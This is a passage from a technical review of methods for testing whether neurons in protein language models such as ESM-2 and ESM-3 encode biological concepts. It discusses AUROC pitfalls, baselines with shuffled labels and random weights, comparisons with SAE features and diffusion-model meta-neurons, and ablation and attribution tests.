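The proof holds for any proteins, any 20 values of which one is highest, and any use the rest of the model makes of them. A table of 20 random numbers therefore scores 1.0, as does a neuron that has no effect on any prediction because its output vector is zero. The sign rule does not prevent this, because a neuron whose 20 values are all negative scores 1.0 on its lowest-ranked amino acid instead. Testing on held-out proteins does not prevent it either, because the score is 1.0 on every set that contains the amino acid.

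A neuron can score well on a single amino acid even if its activation depends only partly on which amino acid is present. Suppose each activation is the sum of a random value fixed for each amino acid and random variation from the context, both normally distributed, and the 20 amino acids are equally common. If the amino acid accounts for about half of the variance, the best single amino acid typically gives an AUROC of 0.88. If it accounts for only a fifth, the AUROC is still about 0.75, which is the cut-off Pomerants and colleagues use to compare models.

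This may explain much of the reason early layers score highest in the repeat study. Little context has reached a residue in the first few layers, so neurons there should behave almost like lookup tables, and deeper neurons less so. This is an inference, and the random-token baseline cannot test it, because a lookup table with random values and a neuron that has learned amino-acid chemistry would both easily beat that baseline. A neuron that has learned chemistry should respond to a sensible choice of amino acids, and testing for that requires baselines that already account for amino acid identity.

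### Random groups and shuffled annotations

For labels that cover several amino acids, the natural baseline is a random group with the same number of amino acids and nearly the same total frequency. The frequency should match because it affects both a group's score and the noise in that score. One draws as many random groups as there are real ones and counts how often a neuron's best real group outscores its best random group. If BLOSUM62 groups match neurons no better than random groups do, they should outscore them about half the time.

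A fair number of wins would occur by chance. BLOSUM62 supplies 46 of the 190 possible pairs of amino acids. A lookup table that gives each amino acid a random value scores 1.0 on the pair with the highest values, and this is a BLOSUM62 pair 24% of the time. For the three highest, the chance of a match is 3.6%, or 41 of 1,140 possible triples. Matches to larger groups are therefore much better evidence of learned similarity than matches to pairs. Single amino acids have no such baseline because all 20 are in the concept set.

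Labels from Swiss-Prot need a different baseline because they come in segments. Scattering a 100-residue domain label over 100 random residues would destroy the bunching that makes chance scores so variable, and the baseline would look too low. It is better to move each segment as a whole. Where it moves depends on which rival explanation the baseline should allow for:

| Where the label moves | What the shuffle keeps | Misleading neuron it exposes |
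|---|---|---|
| A random place in the same protein | Protein and segment length | On throughout one enzyme family, scored on "active site" |
| Another residue of the same amino acid in that protein | Protein and amino acid | On at every serine, scored on "phosphorylated serine" |
| The same positions in another protein | Position and segment length | On at the first 25 positions, scored on "signal peptide" |

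Each of these neurons has a real AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 and scores about the same after the shuffle in its row. The wrong shuffle lowers the score and makes the neuron look impressive. For example, the third neuron responds only to position, but moving signal peptides to random places within their proteins lowers its score sharply.

Shuffling can also replace the correction for multiple tests. One shuffles the annotations 1,000 times, and after each shuffle rescores every neuron on every concept and records the highest score. A real score above 95% of these maxima is significant after allowing for the whole search. Because the neurons and concepts stay the same, this method accounts for their correlations, which Bonferroni's correction does not. It works best when the concepts have similar frequencies. In a mixed set, the rarest concepts produce most of the maxima and make the cut-off needlessly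 strict for common ones, so one can run the procedure separately for each frequency band.

### Networks with untrained weights

The most demanding baseline is the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. That network's scores come from the input, the architecture or the labels, not from training.

In Simon and Zou's shuffled-weight control, described earlier, SAE features still matched single amino acids, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The comparison slightly favours the real model, because they tried 20 SAE settings per layer for it and six for the shuffled model. That difference is unlikely to explain the gap between zero matching features in the shuffled model and as many as 2,548 in the real one.

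The result of zero depends on the measure, though. They required an F1 above 0.5, and a high AUROC would have been much easier to reach. Suppose cysteines make up 1.4% of residues and a fifth of them carry the label "disulfide bond". A feature that is on at exactly the cysteines has an F1 of 0.33 on that label, so it fails their test, but its AUROC is 0.994. An AUROC study of the shuffled network could therefore report excellent "disulfide bond" units, even though the network has learned nothing, unless it compared the labeled cysteines only with other cysteines.

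In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control on English text with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model's residual stream and used another language model to write an explanation of each feature. Their AUROC measures how well that second model, given the explanation, distinguishes tokens that activate the feature from tokens that do not. Because this AUROC scores the explanation, it is not comparable with the AUROC of a neuron scored against a fixed label.

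They compared the trained model with four alternatives, each of which has an equivalent for proteins:

- **All weights random**, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix preserved. This tests what the architecture and token identity can produce.
- **All weights random except the token embeddings**, the learned vectors that represent each token at the input and output. This tests what those vectors already contain.
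- **The weights at the start of training**, which are random but can differ greatly in scale from trained ones.
- **The trained model with a new random vector at every token**, so that the same word has no consistent representation. Scores should fall to chance.

In the largest model, the trained network and the three with random weights had similar scores, while the last control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. The score did not capture how closely features were tied to particular tokens. Features in the random networks tended to activate on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained network became less token-specific in later layers.

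Heap and colleagues' findings fit the results for proteins. Labels that depend on context can distinguish a trained network from a random one, as Simon and Zou's Swiss-Prot concepts did, but a measure that rewards token detectors cannot. The findings also make the explanation of the early-layer scores more plausible, although they come from SAE features in text models, not neurons in ESM.

Claims about amino-acid similarity most need a baseline of neurons with random weights that read the trained embeddings. If training gives isoleucine and valine similar input vectors, even a random neuron will tend to treat them alike, and it will match BLOSUM62 groups more often than random groups of amino acids. The match would then come from the learned embeddings, and the neuron itself would have contributed nothing. Comparing the trained model's neurons with this baseline would show how much the feed-forward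 layers add.

For SAE features, one can also randomise part of the SAE and keep the model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to do this. The first fixes the features' directions at random values, the second fixes the weights that determine when features activate at random values, and the third keeps the directions close to their random starting values. On two language models, the best of these scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on a measure of interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts with a few features. Researchers who report that an SAE found a concept in a protein model should therefore also report how well a partly random SAE scores on the same label.

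## Comparing neurons with other units in the same model

A neuron that beats every baseline may still be only one of many units in its layer that carry information about a concept. Scoring other units from that layer on the same labels shows how much the neuron stands out. Hinjos and Urcelay did this for 110 Swiss-Prot concepts in two ESM-2 models, with 8 million and 650 million parameters.

### Four kinds of unit, one set of labels

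They used one layer of each model, the fourth of six in the smaller and the eighteenth of 33 in the larger. Three of their four kinds of unit have come up before: feed-forward neurons, residual-stream dimensions, and features of the SAEs that Simon and Zou released for those layers. The fourth kind, the "meta-neuron", comes from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Here the data are activation vectors. During training, each real vector $h$ is mixed with noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

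$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon$$

The network takes $h_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict $\epsilon - h$, the direction from the real vector to the noise. After training, it can generate a realistic activation vector by starting from pure noise and repeatedly stepping opposite to the predicted direction. The meta-neurons are the gated neurons in the network's 24 blocks, and they are of the same type as those in ESM-C. Unlike an SAE, the diffusion model does not push most of its units to zero.

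For each concept and each kind of unit, Hinjos and Urcelay first computed every unit's mean activation on labelled and on unlabelled residues, and shortlisted the 512 units with the largest difference. They then chose one unit by cross-validation and scored it on held-out proteins, as described earlier. The mean AUROCs over the 110 concepts were:

| Unit | ESM-2 8M | ESM-2 650M |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 |
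| Neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| SAE features | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Residual-stream dimensions | 0.833 | 0.872 |

Neurons scored higher than SAE features in the smaller model and lower in the larger one. The best meta-neuron outscored the best neuron on 92 of the 110 concepts in the smaller model and on 109 in the larger. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.02 on either side of each mean, but they are probably too narrow because many of the concepts overlap. For example, eight are kinds of zinc finger.

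Neurons did worse than SAE features on the ten whole-protein properties, such as average hydrophobicity. Their mean rank correlation with the true values was 0.563 in the smaller model and 0.373 in the larger, compared with 0.602 and 0.569 for SAE features. Meta-neurons scored highest in the smaller model, at 0.669, and about the same as SAE features in the larger, at 0.555.

### Why neurons fall behind in the larger model

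In the larger model, nine labels for chemical modifications and bonds account for about 60% of the gap between neurons and SAE features on the Swiss-Prot concepts. On these nine, neurons have an average AUROC of 0.945 in the smaller model but only 0.781 in the larger, while SAE features average 0.957 in the smaller model and 0.944 in the larger. On the other 101 concepts, neurons and SAE features in the larger model score almost the same, at 0.856 and 0.866.

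The nine labels include phosphotyrosine, which marks tyrosines that carry a phosphate group. Hinjos and Urcelay did not match labelled and unlabelled residues by amino acid, so if 2.9% of the unlabelled residues are tyrosines, a neuron that is on at every tyrosine and nowhere else scores about 0.986 on this label. The best neuron scored 0.991 in the smaller model and 0.695 in the larger one.

This is probably because the chosen layer of the smaller model has a neuron that cleanly detects tyrosine, while the larger model's does not. Single amino acids are not among the 110 concepts, but labels like this one partly test for them. The comparison may therefore reflect how well each kind of unit isolates amino acids as much as how well it isolates modifications. Scoring the units only on tyrosines would separate these two abilities.

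The shortlist may also have put neurons at a disadvantage, because a difference in mean activation depends on a unit's scale. Suppose one neuron outputs 0.2 on every labelled residue and 0.1 on all the rest. Its AUROC is 1.0, but its means differ by only 0.1. A noisier neuron whose means differ by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, has an AUROC of 0.54 but ranks above it. If 512 neurons are like the second one, they fill the shortlist and the first is excluded before cross-validation.

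This risk is greater in the larger model, where the shortlist keeps 512 of 5,120 neurons, compared with 512 of 1,280 in the smaller model. These counts are high because each ESM-2 layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The shortlist is largely unnecessary, since the rank formula can score every neuron directly.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, found a related problem in TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Sparse probes, which are classifiers restricted to a few units, missed the most selective unit-concept pairs that an exhaustive search found.

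### Unequal numbers of candidates

The four kinds of unit did not have equal chances, because the number of candidates differed. In the smaller model, the chosen layer has 320 residual-stream dimensions, 1,280 neurons and 10,240 SAE features. The diffusion model has 30,720 meta-neurons if all its blocks are included, and Hinjos and Urcelay pooled their activations at three noise levels, which would make about 92,000 candidates. They acknowledge that this pool is larger than the others.

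Testing on held-out proteins corrects for units that were selected because they scored well by chance, but a larger pool is still more likely to contain a unit with a high true AUROC. Suppose the true AUROCs in every pool follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 1,280 units would then average about 0.83 and the best of 92,000 about 0.94, even though neither kind of unit is better on average.

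The number of candidate units cannot explain the whole ranking, because in the smaller model the SAE had eight times as many units as the feed-forward layer and still scored lower. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw the same number of units at random from each pool and find the best unit in each draw.

### Concentration and content

A higher single-unit score can mean that a set of units contains more information about a concept, or only that the same information is concentrated in fewer units. Suppose a concept has four equally common subtypes, and an SAE has one feature for each. Each feature is on at a quarter of the labelled residues and nowhere else, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.625. A meta-neuron that is on for all four subtypes and nowhere else scores 1.0. But the sum of the four features also scores 1.0, so the SAE contains at least as much information about the concept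 as the meta-neuron.

A joint probe tests for this by combining several units into one score. Hinjos and Urcelay used

$$z = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j f_j(x)$$

where the $f_j$ are the activations of $k$ SAE features, and the weights $w_j$ are fitted on the training proteins. The AUROC of $z$ on held-out proteins can then be compared with that of a single meta-neuron. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 features on each concept where the best meta-neuron had beaten the best SAE feature, and recorded the smallest number that matched it:

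| SAE features needed | Concepts, 8M | Concepts, 650M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| No match with up to 20 | 10 | 4 |

The joint probe matched or exceeded the comparison score on 94 of 104 concepts in the smaller model and 101 of 105 in the larger. Most of the shortfalls were small, with a median of about 0.004.

The joint probe's largest shortfall, 0.171, was on "proton acceptor", a type of active site, in the smaller model. The meta-neuron scored 0.803 and the joint probe about 0.63. The best single SAE feature scored 0.715, higher than the joint probe, so the probe probably didn't include that feature. Hinjos and Urcelay chose the probe's features by the difference in mean activation, not by AUROC. A better way of choosing them might have closed this gap, and might have needed fewer features for other concepts.

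A second test used linear regression to predict each winning meta-neuron's activation from all 10,240 SAE features. On held-out data, the regression explained a median of 76% of the variance in the smaller model and 73% in the larger. This is a harder test than the joint probe because the regression has to reproduce the meta-neuron's whole activation, including variation unrelated to the concept.

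The two tests can therefore give different results. For the SH2 domain in the smaller model, the regression explained only 17% of the meta-neuron's variance, yet ten SAE features matched its AUROC. For "disulfide bond", the regression explained 96%, but 20 features scored slightly below the meta-neuron's AUROC of 0.997.

Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that meta-neurons score higher mostly because they concentrate information in single units. This is convincing for the comparison with SAE features. It also fits how meta-neurons are computed, since the diffusion model uses only the activation vector and added noise, which cannot add information about the protein. Hinjos and Urcelay did not run joint probes on the feed-forward neurons, so their study does not show how many of these neurons it would take to match a meta-neuron.

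### Why Simon and Zou's ranking looks so different

Simon and Zou found 2,548 matches for SAE features and 46 for residual-stream dimensions. Hinjos and Urcelay compared the same two kinds of unit in the same model, using one of the same SAEs, and found almost no gap, with mean AUROCs of 0.845 and 0.833.

The SAE has 32 times as many units, which partly explains the difference. At most 25% of the SAE features in a layer matched a concept, compared with 14% of residual-stream dimensions. The number of different concepts matched is a better comparison, because it counts each concept once even if several features match it. SAE features matched up to 143 concepts and residual-stream dimensions up to 15, although the SAE again had more candidates for each concept.

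The measure matters too. Simon and Zou's F1 is domain-adjusted, so a unit finds a whole domain by activating on just one of its residues. Suppose a domain is 100 residues long and domain residues make up 1% of the dataset:

| Unit | Active on | AUROC | Domain-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow feature | 2 residues in every domain, none elsewhere | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Broad neuron | 90% of domain residues, 10% of others | 0.90 | 0.15 |

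The neuron scores much higher than the feature on AUROC but much lower on domain-adjusted F1. The feature is better for finding proteins that contain the domain. Neither unit marks the domain's extent well, because the feature misses most of it and most of the neuron's activations lie outside it.

Sparse units are at a particular disadvantage under AUROC when a label is common. If a unit is active on a fraction $s$ of residues and zero elsewhere, and the label covers a larger fraction $\pi$, its AUROC cannot exceed

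$$\frac{1 + s/\pi}{2}$$

A feature that is active on 5% of residues can therefore score at most 0.57 on a helix label that covers 36%. In Hinjos and Urcelay's results for "helix", the best SAE feature scored 0.615 in the smaller model and the best neuron scored 0.692. In the larger model, the best feature scored 0.553 and the best neuron 0.638.

Simon and Zou's thresholds suit SAE features better than residual-stream dimensions. They scaled each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, then tried cut-offs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the best F1. For an SAE feature, a cut-off of 0 separates active residues from inactive ones. For a dimension that runs from −4 to 6, the five cut-offs fall at −4, −2.5, 1, 2 and 4. The first is useless because it is the dimension's minimum, and the best cut-off may lie between two of the others. The method also scores a dimension poorly if low values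 mark the concept, whereas Hinjos and Urcelay's logistic regression does not.

Hinjos and Urcelay's result may also depend on the measure. They did not compute F1 for the full set of concepts, and they do not claim that meta-neurons would still score highest on it. A study that compares kinds of unit should report both AUROC and a precision-based measure for the same units, with thresholds fitted separately to each unit.

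### Are neurons the right units to study?

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are worth labelling, because each may respond to several unrelated things. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, each neuron responds to multiple features when only 480 neurons encode a protein. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, also describes neurons in protein models as encoding several concepts. It cites Simon and Zou's comparison as support, giving the number of SAE features as 2,309.

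Knauer and colleagues offer a way to measure such mixing. They define a neuron's selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of the neuron's total association with all concepts:

$$\mathrm{selectivity}(i, j) = \frac{I_{ij}}{\sum_c I_{ic}}$$

$I_{ij}$ is the normalised mutual information between neuron $i$ and concept $j$, which is 0 if they are unrelated. If a neuron's $I_{ij}$ is 0.2 for one concept and 0.1 for each of two others, its selectivity for the first is 0.5. Adding overlapping concepts to the list lowers the selectivity without any change in the neuron, so selectivity is only comparable between neurons scored on the same list. In TabPFN, fewer than 1% of units were both significantly associated with a concept and significantly selective for it.

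Much of this evidence, including Simon and Zou's, comes from units other than feed-forward neurons. Knauer and colleagues' units are dimensions of TabPFN's embeddings. The number 480 matches the width of the residual stream in the 35-million-parameter ESM-2.

There is more reason to expect a concept to match a single neuron than a single residual-stream dimension, because a feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. No such function acts on single residual-stream dimensions, so a model could represent the same information there along rotated axes and compute nearly the same outputs.

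Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a similar mix-up made neurons look worse in research on text models. They looked for circuits, the small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the feed-forward layer's outputs, which are sums over many neurons, instead of with the neurons themselves.

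The main test was subject–verb agreement in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of feed-forward outputs. With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost fully, making the neuron circuits about as small as those built from SAE features.

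This is good evidence against dismissing neurons in advance, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because two hundred neurons can control verb agreement and also respond to many other things in other sentences. The sentences also follow a few fixed templates, and Arora and colleagues say that circuits for realistic tasks still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In protein models, the closest evidence is Pomerants and colleagues' small set of repeat neurons, but most of the neurons' labels were amino acids or groups of amino acids, so it is less informative about functional concepts.

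SAE features also have problems. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features miss some of what the model computes. It can split one concept over several features, and a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one does. In *ProtSAE* (2026), Liu, Lei and colleagues report that SAE features in protein models also mix several concepts.

An SAE can also be trained with biological labels, so that certain features are tied to chosen concepts. This may produce more useful features, but it changes what a high score means. A feature trained to predict "zinc binding" should score well on that label if the information is anywhere in the activations. Its score is therefore more like a joint probe's than a neuron's, since the neuron received no labels during training.

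Neurons are a sensible place to start because they require no extra training and the model itself computes them when it processes a protein, unlike SAE features or meta-neurons. If no neuron matches a concept well, SAE features and joint probes can show whether the information is present in another form.

### When no neuron scores well

A low best score for single neurons can be misleading. In the larger ESM-2, the best neuron for phosphotyrosine scored 0.695, but a meta-neuron computed from the same layer's output scored 0.995. Even if much of that higher score comes from recognising tyrosine, the layer clearly contains information that no single shortlisted neuron isolates.

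The sum of many neurons can detect a concept much better than any one of them. Suppose each neuron's activation is on average 0.5 higher on labelled residues than on unlabelled ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the neurons vary independently. One neuron then has an AUROC of 0.64, and the sum of 25 has an AUROC of 0.96. Real neurons do not vary independently, so adding more of them usually helps less than this.

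Correlations between neurons can also make a concept harder to find from single-neuron scores. Suppose neuron A outputs the sum of a concept signal, which is 1 on labelled residues and 0 on others, and an unrelated signal with a standard deviation of 3. Neuron B outputs only the unrelated signal. Their AUROCs are 0.59 and 0.50, but subtracting B from A recovers the concept perfectly. A joint probe that uses only the neurons with the best individual scores would leave out B, so it could not make this subtraction.

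A low score can also result from how a label is defined. Swiss-Prot numbers the zinc fingers in a protein that has several, and Hinjos and Urcelay treat each numbered label, such as "C2H2-type 1", as a separate concept. Suppose a 400-residue protein has four zinc fingers of 23 residues each. A neuron that detects all four perfectly scores only 0.91 on "C2H2-type 1", because the other three fingers count as negatives. In the smaller model, the best neuron scored 0.927 on the unnumbered label "C2H2-type" and between 0.837 and 0.880 on the four numbered ones. The lower scores may mean only that neurons do not distinguish zinc fingers by number.

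The concept may also be easier to find in another layer, since Hinjos and Urcelay examined only one layer of each model. Comparing the best neuron with joint probes at several layers narrows down the possibilities:

| Best neuron | Joint probe on 20 neurons | Probe on the whole activation vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About the same | About the same | One neuron captures most of the readable information |
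| Low | High | High | A few neurons carry it together |
| Low | Low | High | It is spread over many neurons, or the 20 were badly chosen |
| Low | Low | Low | A linear probe cannot read it at this layer, or the label is poor |

The concept may still be present even in the case described by the last row. For example, a linear probe fails if the labelled residues form two clusters on opposite sides of the unlabelled ones, although a nonlinear probe could separate them easily.

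Probes on the whole vector need the same controls as neurons, including matched comparisons, held-out families and a random network. With 1,280 weights to fit, a probe can combine amino acid, position and protein family into a good score without any information specific to the concept.

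## Testing whether the model uses a high-scoring neuron

A high AUROC does not show that later layers use a neuron's activation. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised this problem for text models, where researchers often rank neurons by how much they help a probe predict a linguistic property. They compared three ranking methods and showed that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses.

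Someone who says that a model uses a neuron to recognise zinc fingers is making three claims:

1. The activation predicts the label. AUROC on held-out proteins, with matched comparisons, tests this.
2. Changing the activation changes the model's output.
3. The change is specific to the concept, so it affects predictions that depend on zinc fingers and leaves others largely as they were.

If a neuron's output vector is close to zero, the first claim can be true of it while the second is false. The first two can also be true while the third is false, for example if removing the neuron makes the model worse at predicting every kind of amino acid.

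### Four ways to change an activation

A neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. If a researcher replaces its activation $a_i$ with another value $a_i'$, the residual stream at that residue changes by

$$(a_i' - a_i)\,v_i$$

The tests differ mainly in how they choose $a_i'$.

Ablation sets a neuron's activation to a constant, usually zero or the neuron's mean. Suppose the activation is 5 on labelled residues and 4 on all others. Setting it to zero mostly removes the 4 shared by all residues, which is unrelated to the concept. Setting it to the mean, which is close to 4 for a rare label, removes only the difference that marks the concept. Either method can have the larger effect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that mean ablation damaged their image networks more than zero ablation did.

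Counterfactual replacement takes $a_i'$ from a second input that differs from the first mainly in the concept, such as the same zinc finger with one cysteine changed to serine. The new value is therefore one the model actually produces. The test covers only what differs between the two inputs, so choosing the second input matters as much as choosing the neuron.

The repeat study used attribution, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. An estimate from a single gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose the log-probability of the correct amino acid rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. Replacing an activation of 3 with 0 lowers the log-probability by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. At the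 midpoints of five equal steps from 3 to 0, the average gradient is 0.4, so the estimated effect is 0.4 × (−3), or −1.2. This is close enough for ranking neurons, but the top candidates still need to be tested by actually replacing their activations.

Steering means setting the neuron's activation to a high value and observing what the model produces. It shows that the neuron can shift the output in some direction. It is weaker evidence that the neuron does so within its normal range of activations, especially if the chosen value is far outside that range.

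### Controls for a causal test

The effect of changing a neuron's activation means little without the effect of changing a similar neuron for comparison. The comparison neuron should come from the same layer, because changes in different layers degrade the model's output by different amounts. Its change should also move the residual stream by the same distance, which is $|a_i' - a_i|$ times the length of $v_i$. If one neuron's activation falls by 5 and its output vector has length 2, the residual stream moves by 10. If a randomly chosen neuron has an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 1, setting its activation to zero moves the residual stream by only 0.5, and the neuron will look unimportant whatever either neuron represents.

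The location of the damage can also be misleading. If a neuron is active only in zinc fingers, setting it to zero can directly affect only zinc fingers, so damage concentrated there follows from its high AUROC. A better control subtracts a random vector of the same length at the same residues. If this does as much harm, the test shows only that the model is sensitive to disturbance at those positions.

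Testing the third claim requires one outcome that depends on the concept and another that does not. In a masked language model, a researcher could mask a zinc-binding cysteine, change the neuron's activation at the visible residues around it, and record the probability the model assigns to cysteine at the masked position. The researcher would then repeat the measurement at cysteines that bind nothing and compare the results.

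A test that shows no effect is also ambiguous. If two neurons carry the same signal, removing one may change nothing even though removing both does serious damage. Neurons that seem redundant should therefore be tested in groups.

### The dispute over selective units in image models

Researchers argued about the link between selectivity and importance well before anyone scored neurons in protein models. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, using the index that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units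 "may be misleading".

CCMAS can be high for units that are poor detectors, which might explain the result. But Morcos and colleagues found much the same with mutual information, which credits a unit for information about several classes. They noted a more important limitation, that they had tested selectivity for whole classes and not for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a network uses a unit. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points, so a large loss in one class is hard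 to see in overall accuracy.

In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class for more than half of the units. Some of this comes from picking the largest of 365 drops, which will be sizeable even if the damage is random. With 200 test images per class, a unit whose removal randomly corrected 5% of images and spoiled another 5% would have a largest drop of 6 or 7 points. Drops of 23 points, or of 50 points for waterfalls after removing a waterfall unit, are much larger. The damaged classes also match what the units respond to, which is evidence for the third claim as well as the second.

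Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but found that it predicted the largest drop in accuracy on a single class fairly well. The size of the unit's weights did too, which is another reason to match controls for weight size.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, while cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another network, trained on a larger set of photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*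 (2020), a follow-up study found that less selective networks were more robust to natural kinds of image corruption.

These experiments avoid the redundancy problem because the whole network learns to work without selective units. But they do not show that an ordinary network does not use the selective units it has. The network that Zhou and colleagues studied clearly relied on its bed unit, even though a network trained without one can recognise bedrooms in some other way.

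For protein models, it is better not to average the effect of removing a neuron over all residues. If removing the neuron lowers the log-probability of the correct amino acid by 1 at every labelled residue and has no effect elsewhere, and the label covers 0.1% of residues, the average falls by only 0.001.

### An early ablation test in a protein model

Nori, Singireddy and Ten Have (2023), in *Identification of Knowledge Neurons in Protein Language Models*, trained the smallest ESM-2 to sort enzymes into six classes, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then kept a fraction of the units in its attention layers and set the weights of the rest to zero. With half of the units left, accuracy was 36% when they chose the units to keep by integrated gradients, 29% by activation size and 18% at random.

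Both deliberate ways of choosing units beat random choice at every size, but all the reduced models performed very poorly. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed between keeping 25% of the units and keeping 1%. Setting so many units to zero probably gave the rest of the network inputs unlike any it had received in training. The repeat study used counterfactual values instead, and about 3% of the neurons in each ESM-3 layer, together with the important attention heads, were enough to keep most of the performance. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison only suggests that replacing activations with realistic values works better than setting them to zero.

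### Attribution in the repeat study

After labelling their neurons, Pomerants and colleagues compared the attribution scores of three groups in ESM-3, using only neurons with an AUROC above 0.75:

| Group | Where it matters most | Usual effect on the correct amino acid |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical similarity (BLOSUM62, IMGT and structural propensities) | Early layers | Raises its probability |
| Single amino acids | Later layers | Raises its probability |
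| Repeats | Middle and late layers only | Often lowers its probability |

The first two groups have sizeable effects in most layers. This fits the mechanism that Pomerants and colleagues propose, in which early neurons help build a description of each residue's context, induction heads use it to find the matching residue in the other copy, and late feed-forward layers adjust the final prediction. A separate analysis projected each component's output directly onto the amino-acid predictions. Induction heads in the middle layers favoured the correct amino acid first, followed by feed-forward layers.

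A causal test should measure the direction of a neuron's effect as well as its size. AUROC correctly identifies the repeat neurons as responding to repeats, but many of them make the model less likely to copy. This may be because copying is often wrong in approximate repeats, so a signal that dampens the induction heads could improve predictions overall. The causal scores come only from cases where copying gives the right answer, and such a signal would always look harmful there. Testing the same neurons at positions where the two copies differ would show whether this explanation is right.

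Averages over a group can also hide strong effects. If 50 neurons each raise the log-probability by 0.02 and another 50 each lower it by 0.02, the group's average is zero even though every neuron has an effect.

The study supports the claim that many neurons important for repeats also have a simple description. It does not show that a high AUROC predicts importance, because Pomerants and colleagues selected neurons for importance before scoring them. If 90% of the 3,394 selected neurons and 90% of the other 196,000 or so scored above 0.75, a score above 0.75 would carry no information about importance. The share among the unselected neurons could easily be high, since a neuron needs only a moderate dependence on amino acid identity to reach 0.75.

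### Domain detectors and contact prediction

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (2025), Nainani, Reimer and colleagues combined AUROC with direct causal tests. They studied SAE features in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on contact prediction, the task of predicting which residues lie close together in the folded protein.

One test uses two proteins in which revealing a few hidden residues abruptly changes the model's prediction. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two residues raises contact recovery from 0.02 to 0.58, where 1 is the model's result on the full sequence. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four raises it from 0.06 to 0.86. Replacing a feature's activation in the run with those residues revealed with its value from the run with them hidden tests whether the feature contributes to the improvement.

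Nainani and colleagues could keep 70% of the recovery with only 2,401 combinations of feature and position in MetXA and 1,801 in TOP2, out of more than ten million in each case. They inspected the most important features by hand. Many in an early layer responded to short patterns, such as a position two residues before an isoleucine, and many in later layers responded to whole protein domains.

They then tested 23 of the domain labels on Swiss-Prot proteins. Because these labels apply to whole proteins, they averaged each feature's activation over the 1% of residues where it was most active. They matched proteins with and without the domain by length. The abstract reports that 18 of the 23 features reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, but the counts in the text add up to 17. As in the repeat study, they selected features for importance before scoring them by AUROC, so the high scores do not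 show that good domain detectors tend to be important.

The ablations provide the separate evidence for that step. The table shows how much contact recovery was lost when Nainani and colleagues ablated each group, as a share of the recovery that the layer's features had to supply. The number of feature–position combinations is in brackets.

| Protein and layer | Detectors of the protein's own domain | Detectors of other domains |
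|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 8 | 9.5% (1) | 38.0% (4) |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 7.7% (2) | 29.1% (6) |
| TOP2, layer 12 | 24.6% (3) | 1.6% (2) |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 15.6% (6) | none found |

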